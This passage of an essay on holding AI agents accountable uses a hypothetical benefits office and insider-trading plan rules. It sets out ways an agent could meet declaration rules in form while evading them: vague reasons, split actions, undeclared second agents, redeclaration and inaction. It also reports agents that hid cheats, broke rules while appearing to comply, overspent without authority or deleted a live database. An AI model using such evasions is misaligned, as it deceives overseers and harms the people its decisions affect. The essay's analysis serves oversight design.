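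Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* develops that design. An agent would reopen a plan only when a check requiring almost no effort found an alternative that looked valuable enough in some respect. The check has to take less effort than full deliberation, since otherwise the agent could deliberate from scratch every time. Cariani doubts that deliberating every time will be practical for open-ended tasks such as creative work, but an agent can already reconsider everything about a payment suspension in minutes.

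Coordination is the more important reason for accountability. A claimant who has received a notice about their income may be spending the 14 days collecting payslips. If the agent switches its reason to the unreported move on the thirteenth day, that work is wasted and the claimant has one day to prepare a different answer. The agent and the office lose nothing, so they have little reason to avoid the change unless somebody penalizes them for it.

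An agent may be able to keep most of a plan without making the revision much less likely to succeed. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ways of revising travel itineraries after problems such as cancelled flights and closed attractions. When only one thing had gone wrong, a repair method succeeded nearly as often as full replanning and kept much more of the accepted itinerary. According to Tewari, repair methods in these tests kept 86 to 92 per cent of the itinerary, and replanning kept 57 to 65 per cent. Replanning was more successful only when several things went wrong at once and the strongest model wrote the new plan.

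### Logging, justifying and approving a change

An office could require its agent to log every change of plan, to justify it, or to get approval for it. Logging sets what Tewari calls the price of a change close to zero. A written justification adds very little, because a language model can produce one in seconds. Approval adds more because it takes a person's time.

But even requiring approval may not favour small changes over large ones. If a manager spends five minutes on every revision regardless of its size, the agent has a reason to avoid unnecessary revisions. Once it has to ask anyway, rewriting the whole plan takes no more approval time than changing one step. Tewari shows that a fixed penalty of this kind does not affect the choice between repairing and replanning. The office would need a penalty that rises with the size of the change, for example by making the manager approve each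 altered step separately.

A log is still necessary because a reviewer needs to know which version of the plan was in force when the agent acted, but it can't prevent anything. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

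Yao, who draws on Bratman's work to analyse liability for harm, would use the log to find where the agent departed from the task the man had authorised, which could help a court decide who should pay. To stop the deal, the harness would have had to block the commitment until the man woke up and approved it. It would not have had to require his approval every time the agent changed whom it contacted, since he had left those choices to the agent.

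Baya has a stricter rule about when it can revise a plan. It writes a new program only after the old one reports a failure, and at most three times. The planning model receives its previous program and a limited error message, but nothing from the website. If a task turns out to require something new, Chow and colleagues would send it back to the user. The rule is meant to keep attackers from influencing the new program, but it would also help the benefits office, because a model that repairs a program without access to the claimant's file cannot adjust the new version to disadvantage that claimant.

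The rule's weakness is that a wrong plan may run without producing an error. Suppose the payroll service starts listing back payments under a different name. The program finds none, counts the whole 1,450 as income, and suspends the payment. To catch this, the office would have to write its assumptions into the program as checks, for instance by making it stop whenever a payslip contains a category it does not recognise.

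Under American law, a government agency that wants to rely on new reasons for a decision must make a new decision. The Supreme Court refused to consider Kirstjen Nielsen's additional reasons for ending DACA because she had not made one, even though her reasons had a record, a justification and a senior official's approval.

Under the equivalent rule for an agent, a revised declaration would cover only what the agent does afterwards. A reviewer would judge each earlier step by the version in force when the agent took it. If the revision changes the reason for the action, the agent would also have to repeat any steps that protect the person affected.

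In the benefits case, the agent could replace the payroll service with payslips, log the change and tell the claimant, because the payment would still depend on income. To rely on the unreported move, it would have to send a new notice and wait another 14 days. An office could still deliberately abuse this procedure by starting one decision after another. But changing the reason, unlike changing the data source, would delay each decision by 14 days, and a faster model could not shorten that wait.

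## How the requirement could be met in form and evaded in substance

Since 2000, American securities law has protected executives who sell shares under a plan they adopted in advance. Some appear to have followed their plans exactly and still profited from inside information. Their methods, and the amendments the SEC made in response, are evidence of how people might get around a declaration requirement for AI agents.

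### Trading under a declared plan

Executives may not trade their own company's shares on the basis of important information that the public does not have. Most of them regularly learn such information, so even an executive who sells for an innocent reason risks an accusation. The current text of the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information* (eCFR), gives them a defence if they adopted a written plan for the sale before they learned the information. The plan can fix the amount, price and date of each sale, or contain a "written formula or algorithm, or computer program" that determines them. It can also leave those choices to someone else, as long as that person does not have the inside information.

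The sale must then follow the plan. Executives lose the defence if they change the amount, price or date, or if they make another trade that offsets the planned one.

In *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022), the SEC explains that it intended the defence for cases where inside information "did not factor into the trading decision". A plan that predates the information is evidence that the sale would have happened without it. The plan is used in place of rerunning the decision without the information, which would be the removal test for an operative reason.

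Rule 10b5-1 requires an executive to adopt a trading plan before learning the inside information, whereas an agent required to declare its plan only has to do so before it acts. An executive who hears bad news on Monday, writes a plan on Tuesday and sells on Wednesday has declared the plan before acting, but has no defence under the rule.

### What executives did with their plans

Jagolinzer's *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (2009) found that sales under Rule 10b5-1 plans tended to come after a company had done well and before it did badly. Mondaq's *Rule 10b5-1 Plans Under Scrutiny* gives figures from a 2006 draft of this research, which covered more than 100,000 trades by more than 3,000 executives. Trades under plans beat the market by more than 6 per cent over six months, while executives at the same companies who traded without plans beat it by 1.9 per cent. Plans that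 worked as intended should have produced the smaller advantage.

*Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) used better data, including the date on which executives adopted each plan. It covered 20,595 plans from 2016 to 2020, under which executives sold $105.3 billion of shares. About 14 per cent of the plans began selling within 30 days of adoption, and 1 per cent on the same day. When the first sale came within 30 days, the shares did 2.5 per cent worse than others in their industry over the next six months. When it came after 30 to 60 days, they did 1.5 per cent worse, and beyond 60 days the pattern disappeared.

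Larcker and colleagues also found that 49 per cent of the plans covered only one sale, which makes them hard to distinguish from an ordinary order to sell. The single-sale plans with short waits preceded the largest falls, averaging 4 per cent. In 38 per cent of all plans, selling began before the company announced results for the quarter in which the executive adopted the plan. Senior executives usually have a good idea of those results by the end of the quarter.

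These figures cannot show that any particular executive broke the law, as Larcker and colleagues acknowledge, but reading the plans would have revealed even less. An instruction to sell 10,000 shares on 3 March looks the same whatever the executive knew when writing it, so researchers could detect the gaming only by comparing what happened after thousands of sales. That comparison was difficult because executives filed 99 per cent of the relevant forms on paper, and the SEC destroyed the paper copies after 90 days.

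The executives could also gain an advantage without a false plan, because they could cancel a plan at any time, even after learning inside information. Larcker and colleagues give the example of a drug company executive who arranges to sell shares shortly before the results of a trial come out. The executive can let the plan run after learning that the trial is going badly, or cancel it and sell later at a higher price if the trial is going well.

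Terren Peizer, who ran the health care company Ontrak, was the defendant in the first criminal insider trading case based entirely on such plans. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Chairman and CEO of Publicly Traded Health Care Company Sentenced* (2025), he adopted one plan in May 2021, shortly after learning that Ontrak's relationship with its largest customer was deteriorating. He adopted another in August, minutes after the company's chief negotiator told him that the customer would probably leave. Two brokers, a senior colleague and lawyers warned him to wait before selling, but each time he began selling the next trading day. Six days after he adopted the August plan, Ontrak announced that it had lost the customer, and its shares fell by more than 44 per cent.

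According to the law firm Troutman (2025), Peizer's lawyers argued that he had shown his plans to Ontrak and that its insider trading compliance officer had approved them. But a compliance officer can approve every term of a plan without knowing what the executive heard a few minutes earlier. A jury convicted Peizer in June 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison a year later. President Trump gave him a full pardon in January 2026, and in August the SEC asked to dismiss its lawsuit against him, according to Willkie's *SEC dismisses insider trading case against former healthcare CEO* (2026).

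### What the 2022 amendments changed

The SEC amended the rule in December 2022. Directors and senior officers must now wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and the first sale, and up to 120 days if the company has not yet published its results for that quarter. They can generally have only one plan at a time and one single-sale plan a year. When they adopt a plan, they must certify that they have no inside information, and they must act in good faith for as long as the plan lasts. Peizer could not have sold the next day under these terms, and *Rule 10b5-1 Plans* (2026) describes a repeat of his case as unlikely.

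The waiting period nearly stopped quick sales. Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025), in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, found that the proportion of plan sales made within 90 days of the plan's adoption fell from 31.1 per cent to 1.7 per cent. Plan sales also became a weaker sign that the share price was about to fall, and executives became less likely to make them just before disappointing results.

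It is less clear that executives' overall profits from inside information have fallen. Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025), in *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, linked 158,000 sales to the dates of the plans behind them. They agree that the amendments closed the loopholes, but found no decline in executives' abnormal returns. They suggest that executives had begun to police themselves before the amendments, and that some later shifted to opportunistic trades that the rule only just allows.

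Kim and colleagues found some of this displacement too. The executives who had relied most on quick sales reduced their use of plans by 8.6 percentage points more than others did, and continued to trade opportunistically outside plans. But they did not make many more such trades than before, so the researchers think the amendments mostly reduced the abuse rather than moving it outside plans.

Where trading did improve, the rule may not be the only cause. Honigsberg and Jackson (2026), in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, point out that law firms were urging companies to tighten their own trading policies from 2020. Trading improved most at companies with weak controls, which had the most to fix whether they were responding to the rule or to the law firms' advice. This gives a benefits office reason to expect a rule about its agent's declarations to achieve more if the office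 also changes how it supervises the agent.

### Seven evasions in the benefits office

An agent, or the office that runs it, could formally comply with a declaration requirement in at least seven ways without becoming any easier to hold to account.

| Evasion | Example | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Vague reason | "Suspended in line with office policy" | Specific |
| Over-broad plan | The plan allows the agent to suspend, refer or pay on the same facts | Specific |
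| Action chosen first | The agent picks out someone who complained, then looks for a rule they have broken | Governing |
| Divided action | Many small deductions replace one suspension | Governing |
| Choice made elsewhere | A second agent, which declares nothing, decides whose files to review | Governing |
| Repeated redeclaration | The agent gives a new reason whenever the last one fails | Fixed |
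| Inaction | The agent never processes an application | All five, since there is no declaration |

### Reasons and plans that exclude too little

Vague reasons are common even where the law forbids them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content. Brandes examined 25 such statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule the platform cited, or 24 on a stricter reading. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, so the exact count matters less than how widespread the problem was.

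Checking the form of a declaration does little to prevent evasion. Brandes tested a checker that rejected every decision record with a required field missing, but it accepted a record that had all the fields and left the claim, the rule and the route of challenge empty. EPISTEME similarly requires reasons to be at least 20 characters long, and five of its cheating agents met this requirement with reasons that did not disclose the cheat.

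A better test is whether the reason would exclude anyone. The office could give a person or another model the declaration without the file, describe twenty invented claimants, and ask which of them the declaration would justify suspending. A model could answer in seconds. If the reader could not rule anyone out, the reason would be too vague.

The larger problem is that some honest reasons are hard to state precisely. An agent may suspect that a payslip is forged because several small details look wrong. If the harness rejects that reason as too vague, the agent might declare a more precise one that played no part in its decision, which would mislead the claimant. The office should therefore let the agent declare that it cannot give a precise reason and pass the case to a person, who will need time to review it.

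An over-broad plan with many branches can leave an agent free to choose later what to do, and so can several approved plans for one claimant. The SEC had a similar concern about share trading, where executives could adopt several plans, each specific but with different prices, wait until they had inside information, and then cancel the less profitable ones.

The SEC's remedy of one plan at a time would suit the benefits office if it also required the plan to lead to only one outcome for any given set of recorded facts. The agent would then stop more often, because it could no longer settle an awkward case by choosing whichever branch seemed closest.

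### Actions that come before their reasons

Peizer decided to sell and then adopted a plan that would let him. An agent can similarly select a claimant because they complained, search their file for a breach, and declare whatever it finds before the suspension. The declaration would be true, specific and on time, but it would omit the complaint that prompted the search.

A waiting period would not solve this. It works on executives because inside information loses its value once the company publishes its results. An agent's improper reason usually does not lapse with time. If the agent would suspend a claimant for complaining in March, it can still do so for the same reason in June. The 14 days between notice and suspension give the claimant a chance to reply, but they do not make the agent more honest about its reason.

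The office could instead copy the older part of Rule 10b5-1, which requires traders to adopt a plan before they learn inside information. The agent would have to declare whom it will review and what test it will apply before it could open any file. This order is hard to enforce against executives because, as the SEC notes, outsiders can seldom tell what an executive knew on a given date. It is much easier to enforce with an agent because the harness supplies everything the model reads during a task. The harness can withhold the files until the agent has made its declaration, and its log can prove the order of events.

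The drawback is that the agent cannot take account of anything unusual it finds later without making a new declaration or asking a person. Executives have a similar problem when they need money sooner than their plan allows. Kim and colleagues also found that share prices became slightly less efficient at the companies the amendments affected most, probably because executives' sales had been conveying real information to the market.

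A harness that explains why it rejected a declaration can also help the agent search for an acceptable reason, since the agent can keep trying until one passes. This is harmless when the agent has merely forgotten a label. But if the harness has rejected "the claimant is uncooperative", a reviewer should know about that attempt before reading the acceptable reason that replaced it. The office could attach all rejected declarations to the final one, and send the case to a person after two rejections on substance. Reviewers would then have more to read, including some honest mistakes.

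### Dividing the action or moving the choice

Rule 10b5-1 treats a set of contracts with different brokers as one plan, which must meet the conditions as a whole. If an executive changes one contract, the whole plan counts as changed. These provisions show that the SEC thought about executives dividing up their trades, but they don't show how often anyone did.

Suppose the benefits agent has to declare its reasons for a suspension but not for a small correction. It could deduct 5 per cent of the original payment on ten occasions, each time for a minor but genuine discrepancy, and so halve the payment without ever declaring a reason for a cut that large. The harness could guard against this by adding up each claimant's deductions and requiring a full declaration once they passed, say, 20 per cent in three months.

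Adding up deductions requires a lasting record for each claimant, and some people whose payments needed several corrections would face an unnecessary review. An agent could also stay just below any threshold, for example by stopping at 19 per cent, and still comply. Divakaruni and colleagues suspect some executives of similarly trading at the margin of the amended rule.

The office can also move the real choice to a stage where nobody has to declare anything. Kim and colleagues list a version of this among the criticisms of the original rule. Executives could leave their plans unchanged but influence when the company released its news, so that the planned sales fell on favourable dates. In the benefits office, the program might suspend anyone whose income exceeds 1,200 while another agent chooses which month's payslip it reads. For claimants with irregular earnings, that choice could decide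 whether they are suspended.

When someone else makes the decisions under a plan, Rule 10b5-1 sensibly requires that this person not have the inside information. The office could likewise prevent any agent that selects files or payslips from seeing complaints. But that agent may sometimes need the withheld correspondence, for example to tell apart two claimants with the same name. The office could also extend the declaration requirement to every agent that influences the outcome, but with four agents involved in each of 1,000 suspensions a week, reviewers would receive 4,000 declarations instead of 1,000.

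### Declaring again and not acting

Under the amended rule, any change to the amount, price or timing of a planned trade ends the old plan and starts a new one, with its own waiting period. An executive might try to avoid the delay by keeping a second plan ready. The rule allows a second plan, but if the executive ends the first one early, the waiting period for the second starts that day.

The benefits office needs both parts of this rule. If each new reason only restarted the 14-day notice period, the office could send a notice every week, each giving a different reason, so that one notice period was always about to end. Counting the 14 days from the withdrawal of the previous reason would prevent this. However, an office that had made an honest mistake would have to keep paying for another two weeks, even though the recipient may not be entitled to the money.

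Inaction is the hardest evasion to cover, because the harness can refuse a tool call but has nothing to refuse when an agent leaves an application unopened. The SEC had the same difficulty with cancelled trading plans because, as Mondaq explains, it reasoned that there could be no securities fraud without a trade. The amendments require companies to report cancellations in their quarterly filings, but this has not solved the problem completely. Kim and colleagues found that share prices tended to rise after the reported cancellations. Cancelling plans before a price rise may still have become less common, since there was no complete earlier data for comparison. Kim and colleagues suggest that faster disclosure might deter it.

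Banning cancellation could also do harm. In the theoretical model in *Cancellable Insider Trading Plans* (Lenkey, 2019), a rule that lets executives cancel their trading plans selectively generally leaves both executives and ordinary investors better off, provided that the gap in what they know is large enough. An AI agent's freedom to stop is even more valuable, since stopping is often the safest response to a situation its plan did not cover.

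So the office should not force its agent to finish everything it starts, but it could treat a long delay as a decision. If the agent had not dealt with an application after 30 days, it would have to declare why. These declarations would be of little use in an office with a real backlog, where 2,000 overdue applications might all carry the same truthful reason.

The office would learn more by comparing how long different applicants wait, as researchers did with the results of share sales. If applicants who had complained waited 60 days on average and similar applicants who had not waited 20, the office would have good reason to investigate, whatever reasons the agent had declared. This comparison would also help detect divided actions and choices made elsewhere. But it needs many similar cases and, like the figures on share sales, can't identify which individuals the office treated unfairly.

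### Evasion by people, by training and by models

The best evidence of deliberate evasion concerns people rather than AI agents. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who managed, built or used algorithmic systems at work. Twenty-three said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues making "mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" (their performance targets) and changing it back after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues warn that people may also adjust the timing of entries, describe events favourably or falsify records, but the survey did not count how often this happened.

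The respondents came from an online recruitment service, most had no more than five years' experience, and they described their colleagues. Not all of the resistance was dishonest, since one respondent blamed it on people who were not good with computers. Of the 58 who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the changes positive, and some said staff had become more careful.

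A benefits office could not change its records back after an audit if it kept its agent's declarations in a log that it could only add to. It would be harder to prevent staff from meeting only the letter of a requirement. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of "coffee badging", in which employees who must come to the office swipe their card, stay briefly and leave. Amazon responded by requiring visits to last at least two hours. The benefits office could expect the same sequence of evasions and corrections, since its staff would choose the agent's instructions, files and model.

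Training can produce the same result unintentionally, as it did when Google accidentally penalized a Gemini model's reasoning. The model need not have been trying to deceive anyone.

Some false records probably arise without any pressure to conceal anything. *One note in three* (2026) studied three products that listen to medical consultations and write the notes. One note recorded a heart test as done when staff were still trying to arrange it. Another recorded that the clinician had counselled the patient about the risks of aspirin, although the clinician had only asked whether someone else had done so. A third described a thumb splint as fitted when the clinician had suggested it but then immediately chosen a wrist brace instead.

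A benefits agent could make the same kind of error by declaring that it had checked for a hardship exemption when it had only planned to. The harness can catch this fairly easily, because a real check would have left a tool call in the log. It can't catch a false claim that the agent considered something that doesn't require a tool, such as whether the claimant's explanation was believable.

There is less evidence that models evade rules on their own initiative, and it is harder to interpret. In the test of Gemini 3 described earlier, an agent broke an explicit rule in most runs while its output appeared to comply. The five uninformative reasons in EPISTEME could equally have been attempts to conceal a cheat or careless descriptions of a repair. None of the experiments on agents described so far tested whether a model would divide an action to stay below a threshold, pass a choice to a second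 agent, or leave a task undone to avoid declaring a reason, so these three evasions remain conjecture for models acting alone.

The choice of countermeasures depends on whether the model has merely learned to omit a reason or an official wants to hide it. Rerunning the model on altered files should reveal a learned omission, because the model has no plan to defeat the office's checks. An official, however, can choose which files to rerun, or replace the agent before anyone asks. Another body should therefore be able to run those tests too, and someone outside the office should keep a copy of the log and of the model version the office used.

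## Who reviews the declaration and what follows from a bad one

Even if the benefits agent declares a specific reason, acts on it and cannot replace it afterwards, the claimant gains nothing unless somebody competent examines the declaration and can act if it is bad. Agents make this review harder because they produce declarations much faster than people can read them.

### Five possible reviewers

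In the benefits case, at least five people or bodies could review a declaration.

| Reviewer | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker who gives the agent its task | Stop the suspension before it happens | Has little time, and may have written the faulty instruction |
| The benefits office | Restore payments, correct the agent or remove its powers | Judges its own conduct |
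| A regulator or audit office | Demand logs, test the agent and compare thousands of cases | Rarely looks at one claimant's case |
| A tribunal or court | Overturn the suspension and order payment | Sees only the cases that somebody brings |
| The claimant | Contest a wrong fact | Sees only what the office sends |

The claimant knows at once whether an income of 1,450 is right, but can't find out whether an earlier complaint also influenced the agent. A regulator could find that out by rerunning the agent on altered files, but would not know that one payslip included a back payment. The office therefore has to send the declaration to the claimant and also give an outside body access to the agent. The office's managers count as a forum under Bovens's definition and can act fastest, but they have an obvious motive to go easy on an agent that saves them money.

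### Ten thousand declarations a day

Suppose a national agency's agents make 10,000 declarations a day. At two minutes each, reading them would take about 333 hours, which is a full eight-hour day for about 42 people. Two minutes is enough to notice that a reason is vague, but not to open the file and check whether it is true. Real volumes can be far larger. Brandes reports that the EU's public database of online platforms' content decisions listed more than 4.7 billion statements of reasons on 16 November 2026. Reading those at the same speed would take about 157 million hours.

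Reviewers could read a random sample instead. If 1 per cent of the 10,000 declarations are bad, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one, and takes ten hours to read. This gives the office evidence about the agent for little reading, but the sample would contain only about three of that day's 100 bad declarations. The other 97 people would get no help unless the office traced the three to a common cause. Sampling is also poor at finding rare faults. If one declaration in the 10,000 is bad, the reviewers have a 3 per cent chance of seeing it.

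Another model could read all the declarations. If 100 of 10,000 declarations a day were bad, a model that caught 90 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the good ones would flag 585 a day, 90 of them bad. People could read those 585 in under 20 hours. These detection rates are invented, and real ones would depend on what was wrong with the declarations. Ghosh found that a second model could identify every cheat from agents' final reports, but those agents had openly described what they did. A model that reads only the declaration cannot detect one that is false but convincing.

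Complaints take the office the least work to collect, and they bring in facts from outside the file. For example, a claimant might write that the 1,450 included a one-off back payment, which a reader couldn't tell from the declaration. But people complain only if they receive the reason, understand it and have the energy to argue, and someone who has just lost their income may not.

An agency would probably want all of these. The random sample can reveal what the model and the claimants both miss. An outside body should draw it only after the agents have made their declarations, so that the agency can't prepare the cases.

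### Checking a declaration against the facts

Brandes separates four things that reviewers of a decision record can easily confuse. Conformance means that the required fields are filled in and consistent with one another, which software can check. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough for a reader to understand the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Fidelity means that the record's account of the decision is true. The merits concern whether the decision was right. For the benefits agent, part of adequacy is that the declared reason is specific, and part of fidelity is that this reason governs the decision.

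Brandes then wrote records designed to defeat mechanical checks. In one case, the people labelling a dataset had split two to one over whether an item was a medical device, and Brandes falsified the record to make the vote unanimous. The false record passed all four checks, and nothing in it looked wrong to a reader. Only the labelling platform's log would have exposed the change.

Another record accurately described a mistaken decision. A system had flagged a change to a clinical trial under a rule that covered only changes made after enrolment began, but this change was made earlier. The record also passed the checks, but a reader who compared the stated rule with the listed dates would see that the rule didn't apply. A good record of a wrong decision is therefore useful, because it lets someone who wasn't involved find the error.

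Many real records are too vague for that. Of Brandes's 25 statements under the Digital Services Act, 18 did not explain in free text why the rule applied. Most of those repeated the rule or the category, described the process, or named no rule. One platform filled the required facts field with "VIDE", French for "empty". In the clearest statement, the platform named two permissions that a browser extension requested but did not use, a claim its developer could easily check.

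None of the 25 statements named a route of appeal. This is weak evidence that platforms fail to tell users how to appeal, because the law requires them to put this information in the notice they send to the user, and the public database has no field for it.

Reviewers need evidence from outside the record to check completeness, just as they do to check fidelity. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves this for an agent whose owner claims that a person approves every external email. Suppose the agent sends and logs two approved emails, then sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is now identical to that of an agent that sent only the first two, so nobody can conclude from the log alone that the claim is true. Digital signatures don't help, because they protect only entries in the log. The paper cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions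 and fabrications. A tamper-evident log that the harness kept about itself revealed none of them, while a log outside the harness revealed all 28.

One exception is enough to disprove the claim, though, such as a third email that the mail server shows the agent sent and that a complete list of approvals does not cover. For the benefits office, the payment system's records could serve the same purpose, provided that somebody else runs the system. A reviewer could match every stopped payment against the declarations and find any suspension the agent never declared, but this would not show whether the declared reasons were true.

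The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, starting in December 2027 for many uses. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### Credit denials, where the law demands the real reason

American lenders have had to explain refusals for about half a century. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons or notice of the right to ask for them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not omit a principal reason, even one whose relevance looks obscure, such as the age of the applicant's car. If an application passes an automated score but fails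 a person's assessment, the reasons must come from that assessment, even if the score used the same factors.

The duty is stricter about truth than the Chenery rule, since courts reviewing agencies normally assume that the stated reasons are the real ones. It is looser about timing, because the lender can select its reasons after it has decided and has 30 days to notify the applicant once the application is complete. The lender also need not explain how a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

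The duty to give reasons was still in force in late 2026, although the CFPB had withdrawn related guidance. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists dozens of documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025, including circulars on notices for decisions based on complex algorithms and on the proper use of its sample forms. The CFPB amended the regulation itself in April 2026, effective 21 July, but none of the three changes described in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns this duty.

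One of the changes still makes the notices more important. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use disparate impact, meaning statistical analysis to identify discriminatory lending, under the Act. Comparing many decisions can reveal a bias that no single notice would. Two organisations sued over the amendments on 29 October 2026, according to a press release from a group that represents them, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

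Other authorities are also increasing their scrutiny of banks' use of AI. The Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, and another bank regulator is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI from 1 January 2027, show customers all the data used to refuse them, and let them correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Showing customers the data would help with a problem that the federal notices don't solve.

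There is no agreed way to test whether a notice is accurate. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The paper also examines a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons. In its example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. The method splits those points equally between the two factors.

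| Factor | Points the method assigns | Points removed by correcting it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name the late payments and the inquiries. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would help more than correcting either named factor. Ranking factors by the right-hand column fails in a different case, when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would be listed. The benefits agent that suspends people for either their income or an unreported move has the same problem.

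An accurate notice can also be useless to the person who gets it. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, call this "reasons without recourse". In one example, a standard method gave an applicant four reasons, including age, that the applicant either couldn't change or would gain nothing by changing. Changing either of two other factors, monthly income and multiple credit lines, could have led to approval. Cheon and colleagues propose choosing reasons by how often a change in each factor leads to approval. But the notices also exist to expose discrimination, and a notice that listed only what applicants can change would always omit age.

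The regulation does not settle which purpose should take priority. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) notes that many lists of factors could satisfy the demand for principal reasons. A language model can then turn any of these lists into a fluent letter, but the letter can be no better than the list. In an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained a refusal that another model had decided, and correctly reported the risk estimate and the order of the factors.

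This is another reason for the benefits office to use simple executable plans. If the program suspends a payment only when income exceeds 1,200, nobody has to choose a method for working out which factors mattered most.

### When a declaration turns out to be bad

The obvious remedy is for the tribunal to reverse the decision, restore the payment and order the office to pay what it withheld. Sending the decision back for a better explanation is a weaker remedy, because an agent can supply one within the hour. It also does nothing about an act that nobody can undo. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) mentions one example, a coding agent that deleted a company's live database.

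Someone has to review the declaration for an irreversible act before the harness carries out the call. People can review only a small number of declarations, so the office should also make more acts reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days.

Compensation matters when reversal comes too late. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped the companies' liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Suppose the office pays 2,000 a month for its agent, and an error stops 100 people's payments of 800 a month for three months. They lose 240,000, but under such a cap the office could recover at most 24,000 from the developer. The claimants have no contract with the developer. They will get their money back only if the office is liable for the whole loss, which would also give it a reason to test the agent properly before using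 it.

The office could also take away the agent's power to suspend payments by changing a setting in the harness. If it did this whenever a daily sample of 300 declarations contained eight or more bad ones, an agent with a 1 per cent rate of bad declarations would reach that threshold by chance about one day in 90. An agent with a 5 per cent rate would reach it on about 98 per cent of days. Staff would then have to do the work by hand, which would tempt the office to judge declarations leniently, so an outside body should count the bad ones.

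The remedy is harder to choose when the declaration is false but the rules allow the suspension. Suppose the agent declared the claimant's income as its reason but acted on an earlier complaint, and the income is in fact over the limit. Restoring the payment for good would treat this claimant better than others with the same income, but upholding the suspension would leave the office unpunished for a false declaration. A tribunal could fine the office and restore the payment until the office makes a new decision with proper notice. As with other rulings on declarations, nobody should use this ruling to train the agent's wording.

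### Auditing the system instead

Caputo proposes "deference to audit", in which a judge would ask whether the agency had audited its AI system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to the agency's general expertise. The agency would keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. If an update effectively changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal process.

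The main advantage of an evaluation is that an agency can often reuse it across many decisions. The benefits office could give its agent 2,000 pairs of files that differ only in whether the claimant has complained. If the agent suspended complainants more often, the office would have found a fault that 42 people reading true statements about income would miss. The test would cost the same whether the agent made 10,000 decisions or ten million.

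A good audit doesn't help a claimant much, though. An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time still wrongs 100 people in every 10,000, and each of them needs to know which fact to dispute. A judge also needs to understand what an audit score means. Zhao and colleagues tested a set of rules for spotting agents with more permissions than their task needs. The rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly above the 0.601 achieved by flagging every agent.

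Caputo suggests ways to verify individual reasons and does not propose abolishing them. Audits can find patterns of bad decisions, while declarations can help people contest the decisions that affect them, so the two approaches fit together fairly well.

### Paying for what the agent did, whatever its reasons

A more radical alternative is to ignore reasons and make someone pay whenever the agent does something wrong. Hua and colleagues built a limited version of this. A company that provides an agent promises, for example, that the agent will email only people on a fixed list, and deposits money with an automated contract. Software records the agent's actions and sends the user a signed receipt after each one. A user who finds a violation files a claim and puts down a bond. An independent verifier then checks the record against the promise, without considering the agent's explanation. If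 the agent broke the promise, the contract pays a fixed sum.

If the company doesn't produce the record within three days, or the record doesn't match the receipts, the user wins. The benefits office could adopt the same rule for declarations, because a claimant should not lose an appeal when the office has lost its own log.

In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8 per cent when the agents recorded approvals and other important information in a structured form. Its false-positive rate was about 7 per cent. The system handles only rules that software can check from a faithful record, such as "no suspension without 14 days' notice". It also pays someone registered in the agent's session, and a benefits claimant is usually not registered there.

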